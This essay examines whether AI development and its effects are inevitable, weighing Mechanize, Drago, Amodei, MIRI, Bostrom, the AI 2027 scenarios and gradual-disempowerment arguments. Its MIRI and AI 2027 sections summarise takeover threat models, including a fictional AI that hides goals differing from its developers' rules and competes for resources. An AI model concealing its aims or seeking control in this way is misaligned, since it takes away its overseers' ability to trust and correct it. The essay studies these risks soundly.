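Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come after 2040 as before. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears that humans will lose control of AI, puts it above 50%. The disputed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems improve AI research and the resulting better systems improve it further, without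 needing many more chips. Erdil doubts that the evidence for such a loop is strong enough to justify high confidence.

The founders have not agreed on dates either. In an earlier interview, Patel asked Erdil why fully automating remote work should take another 30 years, and Tamay Besiroglu suggested cutting Erdil's predictions by five years, or 20%. Epoch AI describes a discussion in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett differed by factors of two or three over when AI would reach milestones such as sustained economic growth above 5% a year.

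Erdil may be unsure how hard the remaining research is, but he and his co-authors also concede that people can cause delay. Fourteen years is long enough for governments to change several times. Erdil seems to see this, since Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that civilization needs a plan that makes sense.

### Whether it makes sense to hasten the inevitable

Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to serve individual users, argues in *Technocalvinism* that Mechanize's behaviour contradicts its doctrine. Anyone who truly believed an outcome was inevitable, he says, would not need to do anything for it. He compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and to Calvin, who taught predestination and preached constantly to win converts.

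This objection fails if the arrival date can still change. Suppose automated medical research would prevent ten million deaths a year. Bringing it forward by one year would then save ten million people, even if the research was certain to arrive eventually. Barnett and colleagues expect cures that greatly extend people's lives, so they can consistently call automation inevitable and try to hurry it.

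The same defence can also support delay. If getting cures a year sooner is worth ten million lives, a year of preparation may also be worth a great deal. Suppose that one more year of safety research would cut the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, eight times as many as the delay would lose. All these figures are invented, and different ones could favour speed. Inevitability doesn't affect the comparison, because both sides of it concern timing.

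Mechanize's appeal to what others will do has a similar problem. If competitors would automate the economy just as soon without Mechanize, working there does not save the lives the company promises to save. If the company does bring the date forward, its staff share responsibility for whatever the earlier date causes, good or bad, and cannot say that automation would have come just as soon anyway.

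The recommendation to hasten automation doesn't depend on the claim that full automation is inevitable. If full automation is as good as Barnett and colleagues believe, people have reason to work for it whether or not it is certain, and arguably more reason if it might otherwise never come. Barnett and colleagues use the inevitability claim to answer people who would rather build tools that assist workers.

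*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, makes a related point using British colonies. It argues that the United States, India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent eventually, because Britain was too small to hold them for ever. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. Even if independence was inevitable in all four countries, the people living through it had good reason to care how it happened.

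### Drago's case for steering

Drago also attacks the argument's premises. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that civilizations developed independently of one another. Drago answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although the Maya had long, paved roads. He doubts the usual explanation, that they lacked suitable animals to pull carts, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

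The wheeled toys support Mechanize's argument on one point, since they suggest that people tend to find the same principles. But for centuries nobody in the region used the wheel for transport, and the claim about full automation is a claim about use. Barnett and colleagues could reply that no neighbouring state had carts either, so no society fell behind by going without, whereas countries today compete directly. That reply may well be right, but it relies on competition much more than on the order of discovery.

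Drago notices a shift of this kind in the essay, which first presents technology in general as predetermined and later claims this only for technologies with decisive advantages. He is right that the early statements go too far. Barnett and colleagues can answer that they wrote "to a first approximation", and that their conclusion about AI needs only the narrower claim.

Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because a defender can say that any technology societies did without must not have offered a decisive advantage. The objection is fair if people judge the advantage only after seeing whether societies adopted the technology. Mechanize could answer it by naming the signs of a decisive advantage beforehand and then counting how often societies gave up technologies that had them. The essay gives a list of examples instead. It also sets no deadline for its prediction about AI, so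 the prediction could not fail in any particular year.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before they could compete. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and renewables are now competitive. Drago uses the term "differential technological development" for deliberately advancing some technologies ahead of others.

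Barnett and colleagues might say that the case fits their exception, since electricity is the same product whatever generates it. But that exception covers technologies with ready substitutes, and here people created the substitute by paying for it early. Earlier spending can therefore affect how unique a technology's advantages are. The essay treats uniqueness as a fixed property of each technology, which seems to me its weakest step.

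Drago hopes that AI which helps people with their work could take the place of AI that replaces them. He argues that assistive tools have many more potential customers, so their makers can learn and improve faster. He also thinks the opportunity may close, because ordinary people can pay for these tools only while they still earn wages. Mechanize answers that people become a bottleneck, and that a firm loses more by keeping them involved as the machines improve. Drago concedes that assistive AI may not stay competitive on every task forever.

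Part of his case is out of date because it relied on how clumsy AI agents were in 2025. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel's estimate that AI is probably a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish, though Patel adds that this has not happened yet. The dispute is largely about how long people will remain useful, and a long period of assistance would fit Erdil's median of 2040.

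Other critics object that a single decision can greatly change the course of history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. Barnett and colleagues could answer that survivors would have rebuilt and eventually reached the same technologies. They may be right, but a claim that would hold even after a nuclear war is almost no help in predicting the next fifty years, the period that voters and governments can influence.

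The same critics point to movable type, which Chinese printers had centuries before Gutenberg. They argue that it changed Europe far more, partly because a printer needs far fewer pieces of type for the Latin alphabet than for thousands of Chinese characters. This is evidence against the effects claim, since one invention had different results in different places. It isn't evidence against the development claim, and one participant in the exchange accepts that automation is inevitable but insists that who owns it, and therefore how its benefits are distributed, is not.

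### Who would gain from full automation

The founders' writings support that distinction. Drago quotes an article in which Barnett gave a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Barnett reasoned that companies may be able to multiply AI workers quickly, but not land or energy. When workers are plentiful and the resources they work with are scarce, an extra worker adds little output, so wages fall. They could fall as low as the cost of running an AI system, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

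Mechanize answers that people could live on other income, including government payments. Rich countries already tax and redistribute on a huge scale, even though wealthy people have an interest in preventing it. Mechanize takes this as a sign that the wealthy have limited political power. Drago replies that governments now depend on their citizens' work. He compares a fully automated state to one that depends on oil revenue. Qatar shares its oil wealth with its citizens, but in many other oil states the rulers profit and most people do not. Barnett himself has acknowledged that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

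Neither side can settle this by pointing to existing welfare states, because all of them grew up in economies that needed workers. But the answer shows that Mechanize's optimism depends on politics. Full automation could make nearly everyone rich if the gains are redistributed, but otherwise many people could be unable to earn a living. Barnett and colleagues are therefore close to determinists about the technology's development, but not about its effects. Hurrying the technology also leaves less time to secure the redistribution their good outcome depends on.

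*Water Above the Ocean* argues that the way a society produces things largely determines what the society is like. Rice farming, for example, requires villages to share irrigation, while wheat suits separate family farms. The same reasoning can lead to fear, because it gives little ground for expecting a government to treat its citizens well if it no longer needs their labour. Even so, the paper puts decent odds on a good future, opposes a unilateral American halt, and asks for wise laws and democratic control.

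### Kurzweil, Andreessen and Amodei

Ray Kurzweil made an older argument that a fixed path leads to a good future. In a 2001 essay on what he called the law of accelerating returns, he argued that engineers use each generation of technology to make the next, so progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts money, he added, which raises the rate of growth itself. A particular technique eventually reaches its limits, as the vacuum tube did, but Kurzweil expected a new one to take over, as the transistor had. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

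Kurzweil's argument depends on the development claim, or something close to it. He predicts future capabilities by extending a curve, which works only if people's decisions either make no difference or continue much as before. Researchers dispute whether the curve is independent of those decisions. His utopia also depends on an effects claim, because cheap computing does not by itself give everyone a long and healthy life. Kurzweil answered that information technologies start out expensive but soon become cheap enough for almost everyone. That has been true of mobile phones, but falling prices are less reassuring if people's wages are falling too.

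Marc Andreessen uses Kurzweil's law differently in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The Genetic Literacy Project quotes his call for deliberate acceleration "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". If the law depends on deliberate effort, then unlike the law of gravity, it describes what people can achieve by trying, and they could fail or refuse.

Andreessen's moral language, like his warnings about regulation, assumes that people could slow AI. In a passage quoted by the news site 404 Media, he writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths are a form of murder if AI would have prevented them but somebody stopped it. Jones (2023) quotes another line, "the lightning works for us", which puts humans in charge of nature. Jones also observes that Andreessen treats the settlement of other planets as a question of "when", which gives the manifesto some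 of the tone of inevitability. But its argument depends on the claim that AI would bring great benefits if governments left it to markets, not on inevitability, and critics should press him on that claim.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes how powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In a passage reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, he writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, "unless the risks derail everything", because market forces drive them. But he writes that the risks "are not predetermined" and that people's actions can greatly change how likely they are. He gives this as a reason for Anthropic to talk mostly about risks, where he thinks effort makes the most difference.

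Amodei and the Mechanize founders thus share much of a premise about development, but Mechanize concludes that people should hurry, while Amodei concludes that they should work on what could go wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later described his 2024 essay as the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. The good future in the 2024 essay therefore depends on whether people choose to deal with them. He still called the dangerous passage ahead "inevitable", though by late 2026 he was proposing a waiting period before companies could use a new model to train its successor.

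His picture of a good future would be just as attractive if AI were avoidable. The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway matters more to Anthropic's decision to build it while warning about it. If that claim is true, a cautious company may do some good by being one of the developers. Otherwise, a company that fears the risks could refrain from building it and urge others to stop.

Hopeful writers also disagree about AI's effects. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, charts the debate over AI and jobs by when people expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly they expect the economy to create new jobs. It places Andreessen among "the excited" and Amodei, together with Sam Altman, among "the alarmed". Barnett's forecast for wages would put him nearer to Amodei than to Andreessen, although he founded a company to speed up automation.

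## What arguments for AI catastrophe assume

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to establish that somebody will build a dangerous system and that the system will then do the damage. Leaving aside disasters that come about in other ways,

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built)

If there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 60% chance that it then leads to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The table uses invented figures to compare what people might expect a treaty to do.

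| Expectation | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no treaty | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A treaty makes it less likely that anyone builds it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| A treaty only delays it, and researchers use the time to make it safer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| A treaty makes no lasting difference | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The bottom row is the hard determinist's view. A hard determinist about development must keep the 0.9 no matter what treaties governments sign, so anyone who urges a treaty to stop superintelligence has rejected hard determinism about its development. Someone who wants only a delay may still think superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive eventually, but they also reject the development claim, according to which people can't choose whether or when it arrives.

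### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their title is a conditional claim, and it leaves open whether anyone will build it. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter introduction to the same danger, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can often make a system bigger just by adding chips. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human.
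2. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because nobody can complete long, difficult tasks without working around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish already does this within its game. It changes its plans when an opponent interferes, but always plays to win.
3. Its goals would probably differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers train a neural network rather than designing it part by part. They can test how it behaves, but they have no method for checking which goals the training has produced.
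4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. The system would therefore compete with people for energy, materials and control, and it would win.
5. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure could kill everyone.

MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. If superintelligence is the cause, that figure is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone, so both must be above 90% in their view.

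Their claim about development holds only by default, because it depends on what governments do. MIRI wants a worldwide ban until researchers know how to align such a system, and an "off switch" that would let governments shut down advanced AI projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in a training run and check compliance by tracking AI chips. People could keep using today's safe applications.

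However, MIRI is pessimistic about politics. It thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that long. A cautious company may stop, but the others can continue, and a shutdown will cost more as the economy comes to depend on AI. These are predictions about what people will choose. They are a reason to expect a high P(built), but they don't imply that it would stay high if governments enforced a ban.

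### Whether it matters who "anyone" is

Determinism may survive in the claim about effects. MIRI writes that everyone dies whether a private company or a military builds superintelligence, and whether the country is a liberal democracy or a dictatorship. This closely matches the part of the effects claim that says the result follows "whoever holds it". In symbols,

P(catastrophe | company builds it) ≈ P(catastrophe | government builds it) ≈ 1.

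Critics who think the effects of technology always depend on its social setting will object to this more than to any of MIRI's claims about dates.

MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but it thinks that safe methods exist in principle. On this view, the owner's intentions matter little because nobody knows how to make the machine adopt them.

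A technology's technical results can be independent of who owns it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear bomb test in 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Any government that detonated the same bomb would have got the same explosion, however good its intentions. With better physics, the scientists would have expected a larger explosion, but deciding to wait for that knowledge would have been a social choice.

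MIRI's claim has the same structure, so it does not imply that rules make no difference. A rule could change the result if it made developers wait or use a different method, but not if it only changed who owned the system.

MIRI doubts that researchers will find a safe method in time, partly for social reasons. It accuses AI companies of lax security and poor planning. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence, and disbanded it ten months later after mass resignations. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work, because its organisers would have to pick out the few sound proposals while many people had strong incentives to exaggerate theirs. STS scholars could reasonably respond that a public laboratory with no product to sell might judge proposals better, or wait longer. If so, it would matter who builds the system after all, because that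 would affect which methods the builder used and when.

There is good technical evidence that developers understand little about the AI systems they build. MIRI quotes interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, and they agree that nobody really knows how neural networks work. Near-certain extinction is harder to establish from this evidence, because not knowing which goals a system will have is different from knowing that they will be deadly. MIRI answers that most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, just as most lottery tickets lose. But training favours goals that produce the behaviour developers reward, rather than drawing goals at random, so the lottery comparison works only if goals close to what developers intended are about as deadly as goals far from it.

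MIRI's main reason for thinking so is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people invented junk food. The comparison shows that a trained preference can diverge from its target in new conditions, but not how far it usually diverges. A reader could accept everything MIRI says about developers' ignorance and still put P(catastrophe | built) at 0.5. That reader would disagree with MIRI about machine learning, and calling MIRI determinist would not help settle the disagreement.

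### Bostrom's conjecture and the vulnerable world

Among writers who warn of catastrophe, Bostrom comes closest to saying that nobody can prevent a technology forever. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

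His reason is that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. Funding decisions can bring a capability forward or put it back, but in the long run they do not affect whether people get it. The conjecture therefore says that

P(capability eventually | A) ≈ P(capability eventually | B)

for any two policies that let research in general continue. It covers far more than the claim by Mechanize's founders, who apply theirs only to technologies with large and unique advantages. But it has no dates, and it comes with almost no effects claim. Bostrom writes that having a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

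He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop one that they could have, even though other research went on. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who wants such a ban has to reject the conjecture. MIRI's ban need not conflict with it, because MIRI wants the ban to end once researchers can align a superintelligence.

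The conjecture implies that even a temporary ban would be harder to maintain. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous system costs $10 billion to build today, and general progress halves the cost every two years. After 20 years it would cost about $10 million. Inspectors would have to watch a handful of companies and governments at first, but by then thousands of organisations could afford to build one.

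Bostrom discusses this kind of problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A few malicious people could then have destroyed many cities. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

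The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
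- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to act together, especially when national security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He adds that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed".

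The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future technology will very likely devastate civilization unless governance improves "sufficiently". This is hardly determinism about effects, because the same invention could destroy a world with weak institutions but not one with strong ones. A better criticism is that the hypothesis is partly true by definition if "sufficiently" means "enough to prevent the disaster". Its remaining claim is that some future technology will be too dangerous for ordinary policing and diplomacy to control. The imagined bomb made with glass and a battery illustrates such a technology but is not evidence that one exists.

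The urn is also misleading because it makes inventing look like a blind draw. Bostrom himself adjusts the picture by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, tying some together with elastic, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of prospectors after "gold and glory, and citations". People with those motives will pursue different inventions if governments and funders change the rewards.

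Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also recommends the differential technological development that Drago favours, and notes that it is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism". Even if people will eventually develop everything they can, it matters whether they develop a vaccine before the engineered virus it protects against.

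Bostrom therefore comes close to determinism about whether a capability arrives, but not about when, or in what kind of world. If people can only delay dangerous inventions, lasting safety has to come from something other than preventing them. Bostrom looks to much stronger global governance and, for some dangers, surveillance of everyone at all times. People who find that conclusion disturbing have good reason to examine the completion conjecture closely.

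### One scenario with two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In March 2027 its systems become better than the best human programmers at the coding involved in AI research. By August they surpass people at every part of that research, and by December the company has superintelligence. The story has two alternative endings, "race" and "slowdown".

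The exact months make the forecast look more certain than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story "one of many possible futures", and think events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and no other year more than 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but by that same forecast AGI probably won't arrive then.

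People's decisions drive much of the scenario's plot. In August 2027 White House officials know that the public dislikes AI, but "in their eyes" they must continue or lose catastrophically to China. China has 10% of the world's computing power, against 70% for American companies together, and fears losing the race. It is therefore interested in an arms control treaty, but American diplomats do not take up its approaches. A different president could have accepted them, so the race in the story is still a choice, although everyone involved feels strong pressure to continue.

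On effects, the scenario resembles MIRI's argument up to a point. OpenBrain's training rewards its AI for completing tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check it. The AI ends up with aims that differ from the company's written rules, and hides this. But the scenario reaches different endings from roughly the same premises. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums them up as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

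MIRI's commentary *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the AI 2027 scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path, because the slowdown ending needs several "wildly optimistic miracles". Both treat AI that improves AI as central to the danger. They differ on how likely people are to get a good result by slowing down. That likelihood depends partly on how difficult alignment is and partly on politics.

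The same group, the AI Futures Project, then wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments do much more. The group's announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries scale up slowly instead of racing in secret, and are open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

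This plan belongs in the "only delays it" row of the table. It assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, but that two governments could delay it by ten years and make it much safer. The scenario presents the plan as plausible enough to aim for, but it is not evidence that the two governments would ever agree.

### How "if" becomes "will"

In the 2040 plan, people build superintelligence and are supposed to benefit from it, so the plan cannot assume that superintelligence always destroys humanity. Some readers still take arguments for AI catastrophe to mean that doom is inevitable. Semafor reports that accelerationists have criticised the plan and dismissed the "doomer" notion that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

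MIRI is easier to misread, because it thinks extinction is nearly certain if governments do not intervene, and calls it "the default outcome" in that case. The claim would be a prophecy without that condition, but MIRI says in the heading of its last section that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, which directly denies that it is inevitable. The academic critics who called MIRI fatalistic noticed this possibility but considered it too narrow to change their verdict.

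Part of the confusion comes from the word "inevitable", which can refer either to superintelligence being built or to it causing a catastrophe if it is built. MIRI comes close to saying that superintelligence would certainly be deadly, but campaigns against the idea that nothing can stop companies from building it. Accelerationists who call AI progress unstoppable think superintelligence is bound to be built, but don't think it is bound to be deadly.

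### Losing control gradually

A catastrophe might also come without superintelligence or any sudden event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) assumes only that AI keeps improving in small steps until it can replace people in most of their current roles. This is a much weaker claim about technology than MIRI's. But the argument also requires companies, governments and ordinary people to keep choosing AI over humans, so P(built) is less useful here than the probability that people keep handing over work and decisions without effective limits.

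Their claim about effects is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If AI did this work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want, and people would have fewer ways to make them care.

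Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedies could make other problems worse. For example, if the state replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Drago has the same worry about a fully automated state. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money lobbying against limits, and so gain more profit and influence.

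Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, attacks this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He objects that such gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the risk worse but none that would slow the process, and that they show a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. He expects conflict, perhaps between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

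Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. He notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union, for example, has a tradition of protecting workers and may absorb job losses better than other places.

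He overstates his case when he says the feedback is exclusively harmful. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance through voting, boycotts, strikes, protest and revolution, though they argue that AI would weaken each. A union has little leverage if the employer can replace its members with software. A state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons may be able to stop a protest before it grows. They also propose countermeasures, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic procedures.

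Jedlička does find a gap in how Kulveit and colleagues treat timing. They describe in most detail how weak people would be late in the process, when AI does most of the work, but say much less about what people might do earlier, while employers and governments still need them. A general strike would be far more effective when AI does a tenth of the work than when it does nine-tenths.

But people may not feel much need to strike at that stage. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If something like that happens, most workers won't have serious grievances until they have lost their power. Jedlička's best answer is that people may act early because of what they expect AI to do to them.

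The disagreement affects how likely the whole scenario is. Suppose society has ten chances to change course and a 90% probability of failing each time. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A scenario that seems likely at every step can therefore be unlikely as a whole, which supports Jedlička. But Kulveit and colleagues think each failure makes the next one more likely. If the probability of failing rises by one percentage point each time, from 90% to 99%, the probability of missing all ten is about 57%. These figures are also invented, and they assume that one success is enough, although a law that works for a few years may not last.

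Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would last. The more a limit reduces economic benefits, the more companies gain by getting round it, and countries that give up those benefits may fall behind countries that do not. They expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps" and say that success depends on international coordination. Their most determinist claim is that people who resist the pressure to replace humans "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Taken alone, this claim rules out successful resistance by a group of countries acting together. But they also write that it is "currently possible to intervene", and they call disempowerment a substantial risk, not a certainty. Their view is a soft determinism in which choices matter a good deal now and less later.

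The historical cases don't settle the dispute, because by Jedlička's own account the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The cases show that people resist new machines, but they are weak evidence that resistance changes the eventual outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* also allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. Jedlička's criticism gives good reason to treat gradual disempowerment as one possible path among several. To show that it is unlikely, he would need cases in which people resisted a technology with large economic advantages and kept it limited for decades.

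## Soft determinism: competition as the force behind technology

Many who reject the Mechanize founders' claim still think that people have little choice about technology. They accept that somebody decides on every invention and purchase, but people make these decisions under pressure from rivals. A group that forgoes a useful technology tends to lose money, territory or influence to groups that adopt it, so technology can appear to have a direction of its own.

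Heilbroner, who recommended the phrase "soft determinism", thought technology had been a major historical force only in Western society since about 1700. He attributed this to capitalism, under which markets largely determined which improvements spread, and governments that believed in laissez-faire did little to soften the effects. Nobody directed the whole process, so technical change seemed to descend on people "in a manner as indifferent as it is imperious".

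He still thought societies could influence the direction of technology. The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but it did not become established in either country because there was little government support or market demand for it. It succeeded in America mainly because the government supported it, but also because labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Knowledge and skill also limit what a society can build. James Watt and Matthew Boulton knew what a steam engine required, but had great trouble making a piston that fitted its cylinder.

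Heilbroner saw determinism as a problem of a particular period, in which technology changes fast and the means of controlling it are rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. Citing him as a reason not to attempt control would be odd, since he thought technology looked autonomous because control was lacking.

Even Marx's example of the hand-mill may better illustrate how lords shaped technology than how technology shaped society. In an essay on Marx, MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch's suggestion that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills in favor of central water-mills, which made it easier to extract dues from the peasants.

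### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian who studied the German hydrogenation plants, traced the pressure to technologies that already exist. He wrote about large systems such as electricity supply, which include utility companies, banks, regulators and engineering schools as well as generators and cables. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but as it matures it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum. Owners have sunk money into it, engineers have built careers on it, and customers have bought equipment that works with it, so all of them have reasons to keep it going.

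Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, used London to show how far politics can shape such a system. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single, cheap electricity supply from a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so one person might use several kinds of electricity in a day. British engineers were as competent as American ones, but since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that protected the authority of local governments, and a local council could not regulate a system that spread beyond its borders.

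This arrangement was expensive and did not last. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who uses the same case, says Britain kept its local systems until the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and it moved towards a national grid. But in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, so the case is better evidence of pressure from costs than from war.

London also shows that momentum and competition can work against each other, since momentum protected the small utilities even though large systems had lower costs. A mature technology that resists change is therefore poor evidence that a new one is bound to arrive. Momentum does, however, give a reason to set rules early. Hughes himself believed that people can tame technology. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he cites as evidence the Victorian town councils that held up electrification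 for years.

Dafoe gives early choices less weight. He suspects that many claims of path dependence are overstated, because the winning technology often had a better balance of costs and benefits and would have won anyway. Heavy investment in electric cars in the 1920s might have brought them sooner, but perhaps not much sooner. If Dafoe is right, early rules for AI may matter less than Hughes's theory suggests, at least where they favour a more expensive or less useful design.

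### Dafoe's account of competition

Dafoe set out the competition view most fully in a 2015 paper. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose behaviour the theory would excuse. But he developed the theory in his doctoral research, years before he took the job.

Dafoe complains in his paper that scholars use "technological determinism" mainly to dismiss people they disagree with. He proposes using it for a family of claims that stress technology's autonomy or its power to shape society. He described several of them in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. One is that people can build political aims into physical things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach rioters. Another concerns momentum. A third, from Langdon Winner, is that people drift on a "sea of unintended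 consequences", where neither structure nor choice controls the outcome.

Dafoe is most interested in claims about very long trends. Over thousands of years, societies have become more complex, used more energy, and built taller buildings. He doubts that these trends are simply the sum of what people wanted. Farming spread across much of the world, for example, although the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

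Historians who study a single workshop or committee usually find people arguing, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, and rarely find such forces. Dafoe observes that the closer scholars look, the more likely they are to conclude that human decisions drive technology, while scholars who study centuries tend towards determinism. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some have shown that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown rocks do. Another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to reject this pattern just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water.

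The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses long trends because there is no "technology" in the room where people make decisions. It does not show that technology has a Moon. Scholars who look only at centuries may also miss alternatives that nearly won, since failed designs leave fewer traces. Dafoe accepts that a trend needs a mechanism, and the one he proposes is called military-economic adaptationism. It works like this:

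1. A new technology becomes available. It opens a door, and each group may walk through or ignore it.
2. One group uses the technology in a way that gives it an economic or military advantage.
3. That group can now undersell the others, outbid them for resources, or threaten them.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose resources to the group that did.

The sequence can repeat with each new technology, so ways of life that compete badly become rarer even if the people living them were content. Dafoe describes layers of selection, in which local taste and culture can decide a great deal, but only within what economic and military competition allows. He places the environment above competition, because a society that beats its neighbours can still exhaust its land.

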